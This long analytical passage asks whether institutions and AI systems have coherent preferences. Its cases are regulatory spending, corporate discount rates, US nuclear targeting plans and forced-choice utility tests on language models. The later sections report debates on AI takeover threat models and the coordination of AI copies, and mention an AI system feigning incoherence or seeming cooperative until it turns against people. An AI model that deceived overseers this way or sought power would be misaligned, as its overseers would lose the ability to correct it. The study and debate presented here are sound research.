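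Tengs and John Graham, who supervised her research, then estimated the total loss of life and money from this pattern. They had national figures for 185 of the measures, which together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved 1,230,000 years. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, quotes their two headline results. Moving the money would save another 60,200 lives a year, or save the same number of lives for $31.1 billion less. That saving can exceed the entire $21.4 billion only because some measures save money.

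Graham called the 60,000 deaths "statistical murder". Heinzerling's main objection was that much of the money was not being spent in the first place, so it could not be reallocated. Of the 90 environmental measures among the 185, EPA had put only 11 into force. Yet Tengs stated that she and Graham had assumed zero use for only 20 of the 185, so they must have treated at least 59 of the environmental measures that EPA had not put into force as at least partly in use. Tengs replied that, according to the experts they had consulted, some of these measures might be in use without any rule requiring them. Heinzerling doubted that firms would voluntarily adopt such expensive measures. She also noted that the same measure could appear several times with very different cost estimates. Controlling arsenic at glass plants, for example, cost $2.3 million per year of life saved by one estimate and $51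 million by another.

These objections greatly weaken the 60,000 figure as a criticism of regulators. More than half of the possible gain came from medicine, and less than 2% from moving money within EPA. The objections weaken the finding that prices differ enormously less, because the contrast between the benzene rule and the electricity standard doesn't depend on the total.

Whether such differences are inconsistent depends on what the government values. Tengs and Graham counted only years of life, but controlling a toxic chemical can also prevent non-fatal illnesses and damage to wildlife. They also discounted future years by 5% annually, so a year of life 42 years away counts as about an eighth of a year now. Cancer usually develops slowly, so discounting makes toxin control look expensive. A government that valued wildlife and didn't discount the future could pay very different prices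 for a year of life and still maximise one utility function. Discounting aside, though, the other benefits of the benzene rule would have to be worth nearly $19 million for each year of life it saved.

The law also stops agencies from applying one price. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that EPA may not consider costs when it sets national air quality standards. A different statute requires EPA to justify costs, and in 1991 a federal court overturned the agency's ban on asbestos products under that statute, partly because the court disagreed with EPA's analysis of costs and benefits.

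No single decision-maker made all these choices. Congress wrote the statutes in different decades, and individual doctors decide whether to tell pregnant patients to stop smoking. Experts told Tengs that only about 80% of pregnant smokers got this advice, though it saves more money than it costs. Even analysts disagreed about what a life is worth. Graham and Vaupel (1981) examined 35 studies of health, safety and environmental programmes, 24 of which put a dollar value on a life. Fifteen of those used the earnings a person would lose by dying, which values a retired person's life at almost nothing. By the early 2020s, American agencies mostly used values of somewhat over $10 million per life, but the statutes still differed on whether agencies could base decisions on such values. The country as a whole probably saved fewer lives than it could have for the same money, but that is weak evidence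 that any one decision-maker's preferences violated an axiom.

### One discount rate for every division

A company is closer to a single agent, because its managers answer to one board and usually profess one goal, the value of the company. To compare projects, managers discount future income, and textbooks tell them to use a higher rate for riskier projects. A project that pays a dollar a year forever is worth $12.50 at a discount rate of 8% and $10 at 10%. In surveys, most firms report using a single rate for all projects, typically the company's weighted average cost of capital, or WACC. In *The WACC Fallacy*, Krüger, Landier and Thesmar (2011) looked for the effects of this habit on what firms actually do.

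They studied about 750 American conglomerates a year between 1987 and 2007, giving some 23,000 yearly observations of the smaller divisions. They measured risk by beta, how strongly an asset's returns move with the stock market. They estimated each division's beta from the share prices of companies in its industry, then subtracted the beta of the conglomerate's largest division. A firm that judges every project by the discount rate that suits its main business will overvalue projects in riskier divisions and undervalue projects in safer ones, so a division's investment should rise with this difference. If the firm uses the right rate for each division, the main business's beta should not affect investment in the others.

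Investment did rise with the difference, by 0.018 of a division's assets for each unit of beta. When a division's beta exceeded that of the main business by 0.35, about one standard deviation, its extra investment each year as a share of its assets was

0.018 × 0.35 ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%, which is about a tenth of the average rate of investment. The effect was twice as large in the fastest-growing industries as in the slowest. This fits the explanation, because income that starts at C and grows at a rate g is worth C/(r − g) at a discount rate of r, and a given error in r matters more when g is close to r.

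Krüger and colleagues considered other explanations. A toy maker that expands will also buy more delivery trucks, so cheaper capital for toys could increase investment in trucks without any mistake. But the effect was no stronger in divisions that did a lot of business with the main one. An explanation based on internal politics is harder to dismiss. The effect was statistically clear only where the main business was riskier than the smaller division, and the smaller division therefore got too little money. Managers of the main business may insist on a high rate for every division to keep the cash for themselves, though the estimates are too imprecise to settle this.

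Krüger and colleagues estimated the cost of this error from 6,366 purchases of a business in a different industry. A buyer from a safer industry than its target's will tend to pay too much if it uses its own discount rate. In the week around the announcement, the shares of buyers from safer industries than their targets' did about 0.8% worse than those of other buyers. The average buyer was worth about $2 billion, so the loss was about $16 million per deal, or 8% of the average target's value.

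A firm that uses one discount rate for everything doesn't violate the axioms by doing so, because it can still rank all its projects completely and without cycles. Suppose the rate is 9%. The firm then values a dollar a year at $11.11 whether the income is safe or risky, and will swap a safe business for a risky one if somebody adds a cent. But investors would pay $12.50 for the safe business and $10 for the risky one, so the firm could have sold the safe business, bought the risky one and kept $2.50. It follows a dominated strategy because it ignores market prices, even though its ranking of projects is consistent. The loss therefore isn't evidence that its preferences are inconsistent.

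### Nuclear targets before and after the unified plan

In the 1950s several American commands prepared separately for nuclear war. The Air Force's Strategic Air Command (SAC) had the long-range bombers. From 1951, the development of tactical nuclear weapons brought aircraft carriers and overseas commands into the planning. In *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975) describe fierce disputes between the services over missions and shares of the stockpile, followed by a decade of dissatisfaction with the procedures for coordinating their strikes.

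By March 1960 the Strategic Air Command planned to strike about half of the scheduled targets and other commanders the other half, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a secret briefing for President Kennedy. Commanders often wanted the same target. The commands held conferences to sort out the overlaps, but Gerry Miller, a retired admiral, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Gerry Miller* (1986) that "Nothing was really done about it." In a paper published by the National Security Archive, a research group that gets government records declassified, some planners argued that the overlaps mattered less than they seemed to, because commanders could cancel a second attack once they learned that the first had succeeded. They admitted that this would take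 an elaborate worldwide communications system, which would have had to keep working during a nuclear war.

In August 1960 the Pentagon ordered a joint staff to write one plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. The staff worked at SAC's headquarters under SAC's commander, General Thomas Power. They reduced more than 80,000 potential targets to 3,729 installations, grouped around 1,060 aiming points. The full attack would have used 3,267 weapons, or about three for each aiming point. Kennedy's briefers assured him that the staff had eliminated "unplanned duplication", but the plan still deliberately assigned multiple weapons to many targets.

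Much of it came from the demand for certainty. President Eisenhower had approved a minimum 75% chance that a weapon would reach each target, but the plan averaged 85%. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) cites evidence from Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that planners sought as much as 97% for the first 200 aiming points. If each weapon independently has an even chance of arriving, the chance that at least one of n weapons arrives is 1 − 0.5ⁿ. Two weapons give 75%, three give 87.5%, and five give almost 97%.

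The planners' measure of damage also left out fire and radiation. The National Security Archive notes that their criteria required three 80-kiloton weapons for a Russian city the size of Nagasaki, although a single bomb of about 20 kilotons had devastated Nagasaki in 1945. Estimated deaths from American war plans of the period included 108 million in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and 2.3 million in Poland.

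Eisenhower's science adviser, the Army, the Navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and Pacific all criticised the plan as excessive. The Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) records that the Navy wanted a system for valuing targets that served every command, not just SAC. The Pacific commander's representative complained that the method would lead planners to find a use for every available weapon. Power considered the existing guidance adequate. Burr's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) quotes Admiral Roy Johnson, later Power's deputy on the joint staff, as saying that overkill had built up SAC's prestige and created a need for more forces and a larger budget.

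The Navy's officers were not neutral. As the National Security Archive's *How Much is Enough?* explains, they were arguing that a small force made up mainly of their own missile submarines would be enough to deter an attack. In *Memorandum for the Record*, Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, feared that SAC would get "a budget in such a way that nobody could reexamine it". But in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*, he also gave a more innocent explanation for some of the excess, writing that the target list was probably too big and that the staff had not had enough time to examine everything.

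There is also a reasonable case for redundancy. The planners expected the Soviet Union to attack many American bases but made no specific allowance for this in their calculations, so extra weapons served as insurance. A state that fears failure above all can aim five weapons at one target without being inconsistent. But Army and Navy leaders warned that fallout from the attack would endanger American troops and allies, and an attack that large is harder to defend. If fewer weapons would have destroyed the same targets as reliably, the larger attack was a dominated strategy. SAC's histories differ on whether the fallout would have stayed within the limits the Joint Chiefs had set.

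Although the services shared an enemy, their rivalry shaped this arsenal more than any single aim did. Unifying their plans dealt with the overlaps between commands but left much of the excess in place, because one of the rivals controlled the planning method. The next plan, which took effect in August 1962, gave the president more options, but Burr judges that overkill was still built into it. Planners assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area. The earlier disorder had not made the arsenal safe. The main military drawback of that disorder was that American weapons might destroy one another on the way to their targets, and the unified plan included detailed timetables to prevent this.

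### Why the losses last

An inconsistency becomes a money pump only if somebody can trade on both sides of it. If a bank sells euros for $1.10 and pounds for €1.20, and buys pounds for $1.35, a customer can buy €1.20 for $1.32, exchange the euros for a pound, and sell the pound back for $1.35. The customer will keep doing this until the bank changes its prices or runs out of money.

Tengs calculated that moving $45,000 a year from controls on radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants would pay to screen the 20% of black newborns who weren't being tested for sickle cell anaemia. The children would gain 192 years of life in total, and the workers would lose about three days, since the plants' controls cost $5.4 million per year of life. But nobody can profit from this difference by buying years of life at the lower price and selling them to the EPA at the higher one.

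Someone who gains from an institution's inconsistency may also be able to prolong it. Strategic Air Command gained bombers and influence from a long target list, and its commander ran the staff that wrote the list. By contrast, a customer who exploits a bank's inconsistent prices makes the bank poorer, which gives the bank a reason to change them. In acquisitions, the acquired company's owners collect the overpayment, but only once, and the buyer may not see it as a loss.

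Governments and firms with secure revenue can easily bear such losses. The $21.4 billion in Tengs and Graham's study was about a third of 1% of American national income, and a government can keep collecting taxes even if it spends them badly. A conglomerate worth $2 billion can survive a $16 million mistake. In the acquisitions that Krüger and colleagues studied, buyers' shares rose on average around the announcement, even when the buyer seemed to have used too low a discount rate.

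Firms also compete with each other, not with a perfect standard. If most firms use a single discount rate, none of them falls behind because of it. A firm may also be good enough at something else to make up for the error. Suppose one firm would grow by 12% a year but loses a percentage point of that growth to bad investments, while a perfectly consistent rival grows by 10%. After twenty years, the first firm will be about eight times its original size and its rival less than seven times.

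Competition and incentives do reduce waste when the loss is large and falls on someone who can correct it. Krüger and colleagues found that the distortion was strongest between 1987 and 1996 and weaker later. It was also weaker in divisions that were large compared with the main business, in firms whose divisions differed most in risk, and where the chief executive owned more than 1% of the shares. They explain this pattern by the effort needed to correct the mistake, since managers have to understand why one rate is wrong and then set up a procedure for choosing several. Some of the evidence has other explanations. A chief executive whose wealth is tied up in the company may avoid risky divisions to protect that wealth, and the decline over time may reflect a fall in the extra return that investors demand for holding shares.

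A budget can have the same effect inside a government. In the late 1950s, the Strategic Air Command wanted its own worldwide radio system. Wainstein and colleagues describe how Air Force headquarters, which had already invested more than a third of a billion dollars in a shared system, refused to support what looked like a duplicate. Headquarters would have had to pay for both. By contrast, when the Air Force and the Navy aimed at the same target, neither had to pay for the other's weapon.

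Bales's avoidance premise, that advanced AI will not be exploitable, is therefore too broad if competition is the only reason to expect it. An AI system that trades currencies will meet customers who exploit inconsistent prices within seconds, so its developers will correct the prices or lose money. The same system could make inconsistent choices about safety for years if the people harmed by those choices can't change it. An AI system might still correct itself more readily than a conglomerate does, because it could work out a separate discount rate for every division with almost no effort. This ability would help much less if the system consisted of parts with their own interests, and the part that gained from the error also controlled the method, as SAC did.

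## Comparing AI with organisations by argument and by survey

Inconsistency does governments and firms a lot of harm, which puts them under some pressure to become more consistent, but they can resist that pressure for decades. Grace expects AI systems to face similar pressure, which could act in several ways. A system may notice that its conflicting preferences waste effort and reform itself, its makers may reform it, or less wasteful rivals may beat it.

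### A pressure of unknown strength

Grace imagines an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for evening-only use. The owner now pays $6 for less access than the $5 membership gave. If the assistant wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, but weighs the two differently in each deal, it has a reason to settle on one weighting. An observer could instead suppose that it wanted exactly this series of deals.

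The pressure therefore depends on what a system wants as well as on what it does. Grace compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument.

Couples can say what they want, but it is much less clear what counts as a preference inside a machine. In the replies to Grace's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo compared utility functions to health points in video games, which fall when a character is injured, until at zero the character dies. People could prove theorems about health points, but a surgeon who tried to design an artificial liver with as many of them as possible would learn nothing about livers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that such theorems would still be a great advance if they helped doctors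 decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but still thought they would not help anyone design a liver. Organisations raise the same difficulty, because a health ministry's preferences could be those in its founding statute, those its budget implies or those its officials hold, and these may conflict.

Shah and Grace found in the same exchange that they disagreed less than they had thought. Both accepted that a system with weak goals, meaning some drive towards certain outcomes at least some of the time, has a reason to pursue them more consistently. Shah doubted an earlier step in the argument, from being intelligent to having any goals at all. Neither knew how the pressure towards consistency changes as a system becomes more consistent. It might be strong as soon as a system has slight goals, or stay weak until the system is nearly a perfect maximiser. Most companies and agencies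 are somewhere in between, and they become more consistent only slowly, which suggests that the pressure there can be weak, at least for systems made of people.

Attempts at reform can also fail. In her 2022 essay, Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its view of oranges and pears is inconsistent and decides to value them equally. But it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, so its preferences still form a cycle. Grace guesses that such failures are rarer than successes, but doesn't know.

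Some useful systems might face no pressure to become coherent. A robot could tidy a house by following a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north", none of which would lead it to examine its own preferences. Customers might even prefer this robot if a maximiser with slightly wrong goals does a lot of damage, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in ways nobody foresaw.

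### The same argument about corporations

Grace then takes the basic case for an AI catastrophe and replaces the AI systems with corporations. The table gives the main steps, with examples of how each might apply to a company.

| Step | Reasons in the case of AI | Application to corporations |
|---|---|---|
| They will pursue goals | Goal-directed systems are worth more to their owners, and inconsistent ones are under pressure to change | Investors want companies to pursue profit, and inconsistent companies waste money |
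| Their goals will be very bad for people | Nobody can specify human values exactly or reliably give a system a chosen goal | Maximising revenue may serve a company well for a time and then harm everyone else |
| They will take control | They will be more capable than people, and will win quickly or gradually accumulate power | A large company can do things that no individual can, and it accumulates money and influence |

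One supporting reason, that machine learning may produce goals nobody intended, doesn't apply to corporations, but Grace doesn't think the argument needs it. If the argument were sound as it stands, corporations should be on course to destroy or subjugate humanity. She accepts that corporations have real problems of the kind it describes, but most people don't regard those problems as a threat to human survival, so she concludes that the argument proves too much.

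Defenders of the argument can reply that corporations have limits that AI systems will lack. Grace mentions three possibilities: the people in a corporation can partly restrain it, corporations aren't intelligent enough, or they aren't coherent enough. A defender who relies on one of these has to add it to the argument about AI and show that it matters there.

These explanations have different implications for AI. If the safeguard against corporations is that employees can refuse orders or leak documents, a company loses it when it replaces them with software, however inconsistent the software is. If the safeguard is limited intelligence, greater capability removes it. The danger depends on AI becoming more coherent only if the safeguard is incoherence. Grace doesn't choose between these explanations, and the success of large companies doesn't show which is right.

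Her second step also looks weaker for corporations than for AI. A company's goals differ from its customers' goals, but it usually has to sell them something they want. Grace notes that the overlap is large enough for many people to want corporations to exist. She thinks AI systems trained on human examples might also end up with goals close enough to ours. If so, the comparison with corporations is reassuring mainly because of the goals' content rather than coherence.

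### Governments and copies of one system

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, answered that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than the rest of humanity. Even Walmart, the largest private employer, has only about two million staff, or roughly one in four thousand of the world's people. A company's employees also share its aims only in part and have difficulty coordinating. By contrast, Jenner and Treutlein expect AI developers to keep building more capable systems until some could overpower everyone else.

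Jenner and Treutlein also removed coherence from the argument. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, whether or not it maximises a utility function. People will want AI systems to achieve increasingly difficult things, partly because of competition. If one political party uses an AI system to place its advertisements, the other needs a system that can beat it. A system that reliably does what humanity as a whole can't must find methods nobody has tried, and they worry that many of these would involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. This argument for danger doesn't depend on the theorems about preferences, but it still assumes that the system reliably achieves its objective.

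Another critic of Grace's comparison argued that she had chosen the wrong organisations. The governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company, and the greatest risks should come from the most powerful organisations. If people who had never formed a group larger than a family asked whether larger groups were dangerous, it would be a mistake to tell them only about companies. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them, and some have brought disaster on millions of people. But no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever. The critic wasn't sure whether this record supported the argument about AI or undermined it.

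The claim that incoherence protects people fits the record of governments less well than that of companies. Rivalry between the American armed services helped produce a nuclear plan with more weapons than its critics thought necessary. A government can evidently acquire the means to kill hundreds of millions of people while its departments work against each other. Companies may look so harmless partly because governments restrain them. No government would let a company keep nuclear weapons, for example.

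Jenner and Treutlein's point about employees suggests a further difference. A company's staff want promotions, shorter hours and credit for their work, whereas copies of one AI system would have had the same training, could exchange information quickly and might all want the same outcome. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will coordinate better than people, and she attributes most human power to coordination and shared knowledge, not to individual intelligence. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. A single AI system slightly cleverer than von Neumann could not match an organisation of that size, but a hundred thousand copies of it might.

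However, identical training doesn't guarantee identical aims. Two copies that each try to increase the balance of their own account are competitors. Copies that negotiate for a buyer and a seller have opposing instructions and different private information. A reader of Jenner and Treutlein's essay also thought that coordination is especially hard when it has to be secret. Only 168 soldiers began the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire, but a modern soldier with far better weapons can't seize even a small city alone. Military coups, which require many people to trust others who are breaking their promises to the state, often fail.

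Jenner and Treutlein's side replied that AI systems might not need to conspire or share a goal, and nobody would have to seize power. The systems could obey the law and work for human owners while those owners found it increasingly hard to get what they wanted from the economy.

### Fourteen volunteers and sixty entities

These arguments rely on impressions of how coherent companies, governments and AI systems are. In 2023, Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, tried to collect such impressions systematically. He recruited 14 people he knew who had PhDs or were pursuing them. Most had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning, and the rest in one of the two.

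| Task | Volunteers |
|---|---|
| List machine-learning models of varying capability | 1 |
| List varied non-human organisms | 1 |
| List well-known people of varying intelligence | 1 |
| List varied institutions, such as companies, governments and charities | 1 |
| Rank all 60 entities by intelligence | 5 |
| Rank all 60 entities by coherence | 6 |

The numbers add up to 15 because the person who listed the organisms also ranked entities by intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the volunteers his hypothesis that smarter entities are less coherent, and he gave each of them the entities in random order. He asked nobody to rank both intelligence and coherence, so that no one would think about how the two were related.

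The intelligence question was "How intelligent is this entity?" Under its instructions, this meant capability, not competence, and volunteers were to ignore, as far as possible, how effectively an entity used its intelligence. The coherence question had three versions, which Sohl-Dickstein intended to be equivalent. They were how well a volunteer could explain the entity's behaviour as "trying to optimize a single fixed utility function", how well that behaviour fit "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and to what degree it was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". For machine-learning models, volunteers were to consider how a model behaved in use, not during training.

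Sohl-Dickstein averaged each entity's rankings for intelligence and coherence. Among living creatures, institutions and machine-learning models alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Jakub called the relationship strong for living creatures and models and moderate for institutions. The US Congress ranked among the least coherent institutions.

The volunteers also judged AI models to be much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein wondered whether evolution explains this, because greater intelligence persists in a species only if it helps the animals that have it survive and reproduce. He proposed testing whether longer-lived institutions are more coherent than others of similar intelligence. He also suggested that organisations' internal rules might let them pursue a goal more coherently than any person could. If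 so, developers might gain more from getting many models to work together than from making each one more powerful.

The volunteers largely agreed about intelligence, but their coherence rankings differed greatly. Sohl-Dickstein noted that the uncertainty in the averages was still smaller than the effect he found. But that uncertainty only measures how much the averages might change with other volunteers of the same kind, not whether the volunteers understood the question as he intended. He suspected that they had interpreted it in different ways.

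### What the rankings measured

Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and described its results as the subjective judgements of a small group with similar backgrounds. In the discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reader who checked the data found that only two of the five people who ranked intelligence had put GPT-3, a language model from 2020, above an oak tree. The reader also thought that the results for humans alone gave the hypothesis little support. The volunteer who listed the humans hadn't wanted to name anyone as unusually stupid, so the list ran only from average to high intelligence.

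Comparisons between people and organisations are particularly weak. At least one volunteer saw no better way to compare them than to rank every organisation above every individual human, because organisations are made of humans. That assumption can't explain the pattern among organisations, but it undermines any conclusion that companies are smarter than their employees.

The way the volunteer chose the organisations could explain why the survey found a negative relationship between intelligence and coherence among them. Suppose the two qualities are unrelated, so that a quarter of all organisations have both, a quarter only intelligence, a quarter only coherence and a quarter neither. Organisations with neither quality rarely become well known, so a volunteer is unlikely to list them. Of those left, only half of the intelligent ones are coherent, but all of the unintelligent ones are. One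 reader suspected that this kind of selection produced the result for organisations, but did not think it accounted for the results for plants and animals.

For those, a likelier explanation is that the volunteers mistook simplicity for coherence. An oak tree in a box with a lever that dispensed water wouldn't pull the lever when it was dry, but the tree still seems coherent because a very simple description covers everything it does. A person who runs the heater with the window open seems to undermine their own efforts, whereas a thermostat that does the same just seems unable to close windows. A more capable entity has more options, and therefore more ways to fall visibly short of its best. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged a similar possibility. Crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, but people understand fewer of the reasons for what crows do.

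The three versions of the coherence question can also have different answers. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objected that Sohl-Dickstein had combined at least two ideas. A hospital that treats patients, trains doctors and does research would be hard to describe with one simple goal, but its activities can support each other. A person who repeatedly makes and abandons the same commitment has a simple goal but still undermines it. If volunteers gave low ranks to entities like the hospital, they were measuring how many things an entity does, not whether it wastes its efforts.

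Sohl-Dickstein proposed measuring organisations less subjectively, by estimating what share of their staff, money or time goes to activities not directly linked to their mission. Researchers would still have to decide difficult cases, such as whether a charity's fundraising counts. Studies of waste in firms and agencies come closer to this than the rankings do, and the 2026 experiments that Anthropic published replaced opinions about AI models with measurements of their errors. The survey is weak evidence that intelligence reduces coherence, but better evidence that well-informed people don't regard powerful institutions as single-minded, since even volunteers who knew nothing of the hypothesis ranked Congress near the bottom for coherence.

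### Capability multiplied by coherence

Even if the survey were right about coherence, it would not settle whether AI is safe. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, made this point in the discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* by imagining amoebas carrying out the same survey. They find that smarter creatures are less coherent and conclude that humans are unlikely to harm them. But people kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, usually without knowing it. Similarly, Congress passes laws that bind everyone, regardless of how coherent it is. Gwern argued that, to reassure us, someone would have to show that incoherence reduces the danger by more than the additional power increases it.

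Sohl-Dickstein had already acknowledged part of this problem. He wrote that the capability an entity effectively applies to an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it uses coherently:

effective capability = raw capability × coherent share

If raw capability grows quickly enough, an entity can become less coherent and still get better at achieving its objectives. The figures below are invented.

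| | Raw capability | Coherent share | Effective capability | Capability left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small organisation | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| Large organisation | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 70 |
| Very large organisation | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 900 |

The large organisation is a third as coherent as the small one, but it applies more than three times as much capability to its objective. It would be less effective than the small one only if its coherent share fell below 0.09. In general, effective capability rises whenever raw capability grows by a larger factor than the coherent share shrinks by.

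Kokotajlo proposed almost the same product, intelligence multiplied by coherence, and suggested substituting it for "intelligence" in the usual arguments about AI risk. He thought the arguments would still hold, because developers select and train systems to get things done, which requires both qualities, and because few customers would want a very intelligent system that kept undermining itself. He also denied that people who worry about AI risk assume AI will be more coherent than humans. He was planning for AI systems that would, at least at first, be about as incoherent as people.

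Google is plausibly less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable. A commenter who made this point in the discussion of *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* explained it by distinguishing relative from absolute coherence. Relative coherence is how well an entity organises its parts compared with what small rearrangements could achieve. Absolute coherence is its ability to make many parts work together at all. Ten people in one office may miss few opportunities to help one another, while a company with thousands of teams misses many, but only the large company can run a search engine for billions of people.

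Multiplying the two numbers is harder in practice than in the table, because most measures of capability already include the effects of incoherence. Google's revenue is what it earns after its teams duplicate work and cancel each other's projects, so multiplying that revenue by a coherent share would count the waste twice. Gwern doubted that anyone could measure an entity's power without including its difficulty in being coherent. Doing so would require knowing what a perfectly coherent version of it could achieve. The survey's instructions were meant to avoid this problem by having volunteers ignore how well an entity used its intelligence, but as a result the survey produced no ranking of what the entities could actually do.

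The product also leaves out the effects of capability that doesn't serve an organisation's objective. In the table, the large organisation has 70 such units and the small one has one. Some of that effort cancels out, as when one team digs a hole and another fills it in. But if 70 of a company's 100 factories ignore its strategy, those 70 still pollute. The company's force, or total effect, could be much closer to 100 than to 30.

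Independent efforts also do not cancel out completely. Suppose that each of 100 departments pushes house prices up or down by one unit, at random. The typical net change is about 10 units, or 10% of the total effort. With 10,000 departments, it is about 100 units, which is only 1% of the total effort but a change ten times as large for buyers and sellers. Gwern compared this to an insurance company that sells more policies. Its losses become more predictable as a percentage, but its worst possible loss keeps growing.

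For some kinds of harm, however, the product makes incoherent bodies look more dangerous than they are. Suppose a secret plan to seize power has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the chance that each step goes as intended equals the organisation's coherent share. The small organisation's chance of completing the plan is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The large one's is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, and its extra resources help only if it can retry failed steps or check the work. This supports Sohl-Dickstein's narrower conclusion that superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal is unlikely, provided that AI systems do become less coherent. The argument doesn't apply to harms that need no plan, such as pollution. Sohl-Dickstein expected incoherent AI to cause harms like those from industrial accidents or misinformation, and Jakub reports that he later called losing control of a collection of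 hot messes a worryingly plausible risk.

Sohl-Dickstein also thought incoherence had the advantage of being obvious at every stage of an AI system's development, whereas a coherent system with the wrong goal might seem cooperative until it had a reason to act against people. Jakub objected that a very capable and coherent system could pretend to be less coherent than it was. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that sufficiently intelligent systems might also use their intelligence to become more coherent, and suggested watching for the point at which intelligence and coherence begin to rise together. But people who notice a system's incoherence may not be able to correct it, just as critics inside the American government failed to remove much of the excess from the nuclear plan.

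## Choice experiments on whether language models' preferences become coherent with scale

The volunteers in Sohl-Dickstein's survey ranked the more capable AI models as less coherent. Researchers who gave models choices have mostly found that the more capable ones are more coherent. Both results can be right, because the choice experiments measure axiom coherence, which requires an agent's choices to fit together but not to serve one goal. If larger models' choices fit a utility function better, that supports the third step of the coherence argument, that advanced AI will behave as if it maximises expected utility. But in a 2026 experiment, models whose choices looked consistent often responded wrongly when one of the options improved.

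### How researchers fit a utility function

In a forced-choice test, a language model is given two options and must answer with the letter of one of them. Many models favour either the first or the second position, so researchers usually ask about each pair in both orders. They may also repeat the question and record the percentage of times the model picks each option.

Suppose a language model answers 20 times for each pair. It picks a horse over a kayak 14 times, and a kayak over a cloud storage account 17 times. A method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone assumes that each option's utility varies from one answer to the next around a fixed average, in the shape of a bell curve. If μ is an option's average utility and σ² its variance, the chance of picking x over y is

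P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. To keep the example simple, let the square root equal 1 for every pair. Picking the horse 70% of the time then puts it 0.52 above the kayak, and picking the kayak 85% of the time puts it 1.04 above the storage account. The horse should therefore be 1.56 above the storage account and win 94% of the time, or about 19 times in 20. If it does, three numbers describe all the choices. If it wins only eight times, no numbers will fit, because the horse would have to rank both above and below the storage account.

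The Bradley–Terry method is almost the same but replaces the bell curve with a logistic one:

P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β(x) − β(y)))

Researchers can fit the utilities to a language model's choices in some of the pairs and check whether they predict its choices in the remaining pairs. The utility functions in Shah's objection can fit any behaviour, but these utilities apply to a fixed list of options and would fail to predict the choices of a model that answered at random.

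The other common test counts preference cycles. Three options make three pairs, and each pair has two possible answers, so there are eight patterns of choice. Six are rankings and two are cycles. Random answers would therefore produce a cycle in a quarter of triples on average.

A language model with a true ranking may still make mistakes. If it gives the wrong answer to each pair with probability e, the chance of a cycle is

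(1−e)²e + e²(1−e) = e(1−e)

A model's choices among three options form a cycle if it makes a mistake only about the best and worst options, or only about the other two pairs. An error rate of 10% produces cycles in 9% of triples, and an error rate of 1% in about 1%. Mistakes should be most common between options of nearly equal value, but these rarely cause cycles, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking produces another ranking. A model can therefore have a low cycle rate and still choose inconsistently between options of similar value.

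### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave such a test to 23 language models, ranging from small open models to GPT-4o. They wrote about 500 short descriptions of outcomes (a later study counted 510). These included the model receiving a kayak, the model becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, the United States introducing a carbon tax, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models had to say which of two outcomes they would prefer. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, the researchers concentrated on pairs with similar estimated utilities and on outcomes they had seldom tested.

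Cycles became much rarer as models grew more capable and fell below 1% of triples in the largest. The fitted utilities also predicted a growing share of the choices. By the same measure, the national electorates that Barbaro and Kurella studied look very consistent too.

Mazeika and colleagues then trained linear predictors to estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity as it processed the outcome's description. These predictors worked better in larger models, which suggests that the utilities correspond to something the models compute.

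The independence axiom concerns gambles, which low cycle rates and good fits on definite outcomes don't test. The researchers therefore offered the models gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They compared the utility of each gamble with the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes. The difference shrank in larger models. It also shrank when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves, as when the utility of a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 was compared with the utilities of victories by particular candidates. This is evidence for expected utility, because the utilities of the prizes came from choices between outcomes. But a small average error doesn't rule out the Allais pattern, which shows up only in certain combinations of gambles.

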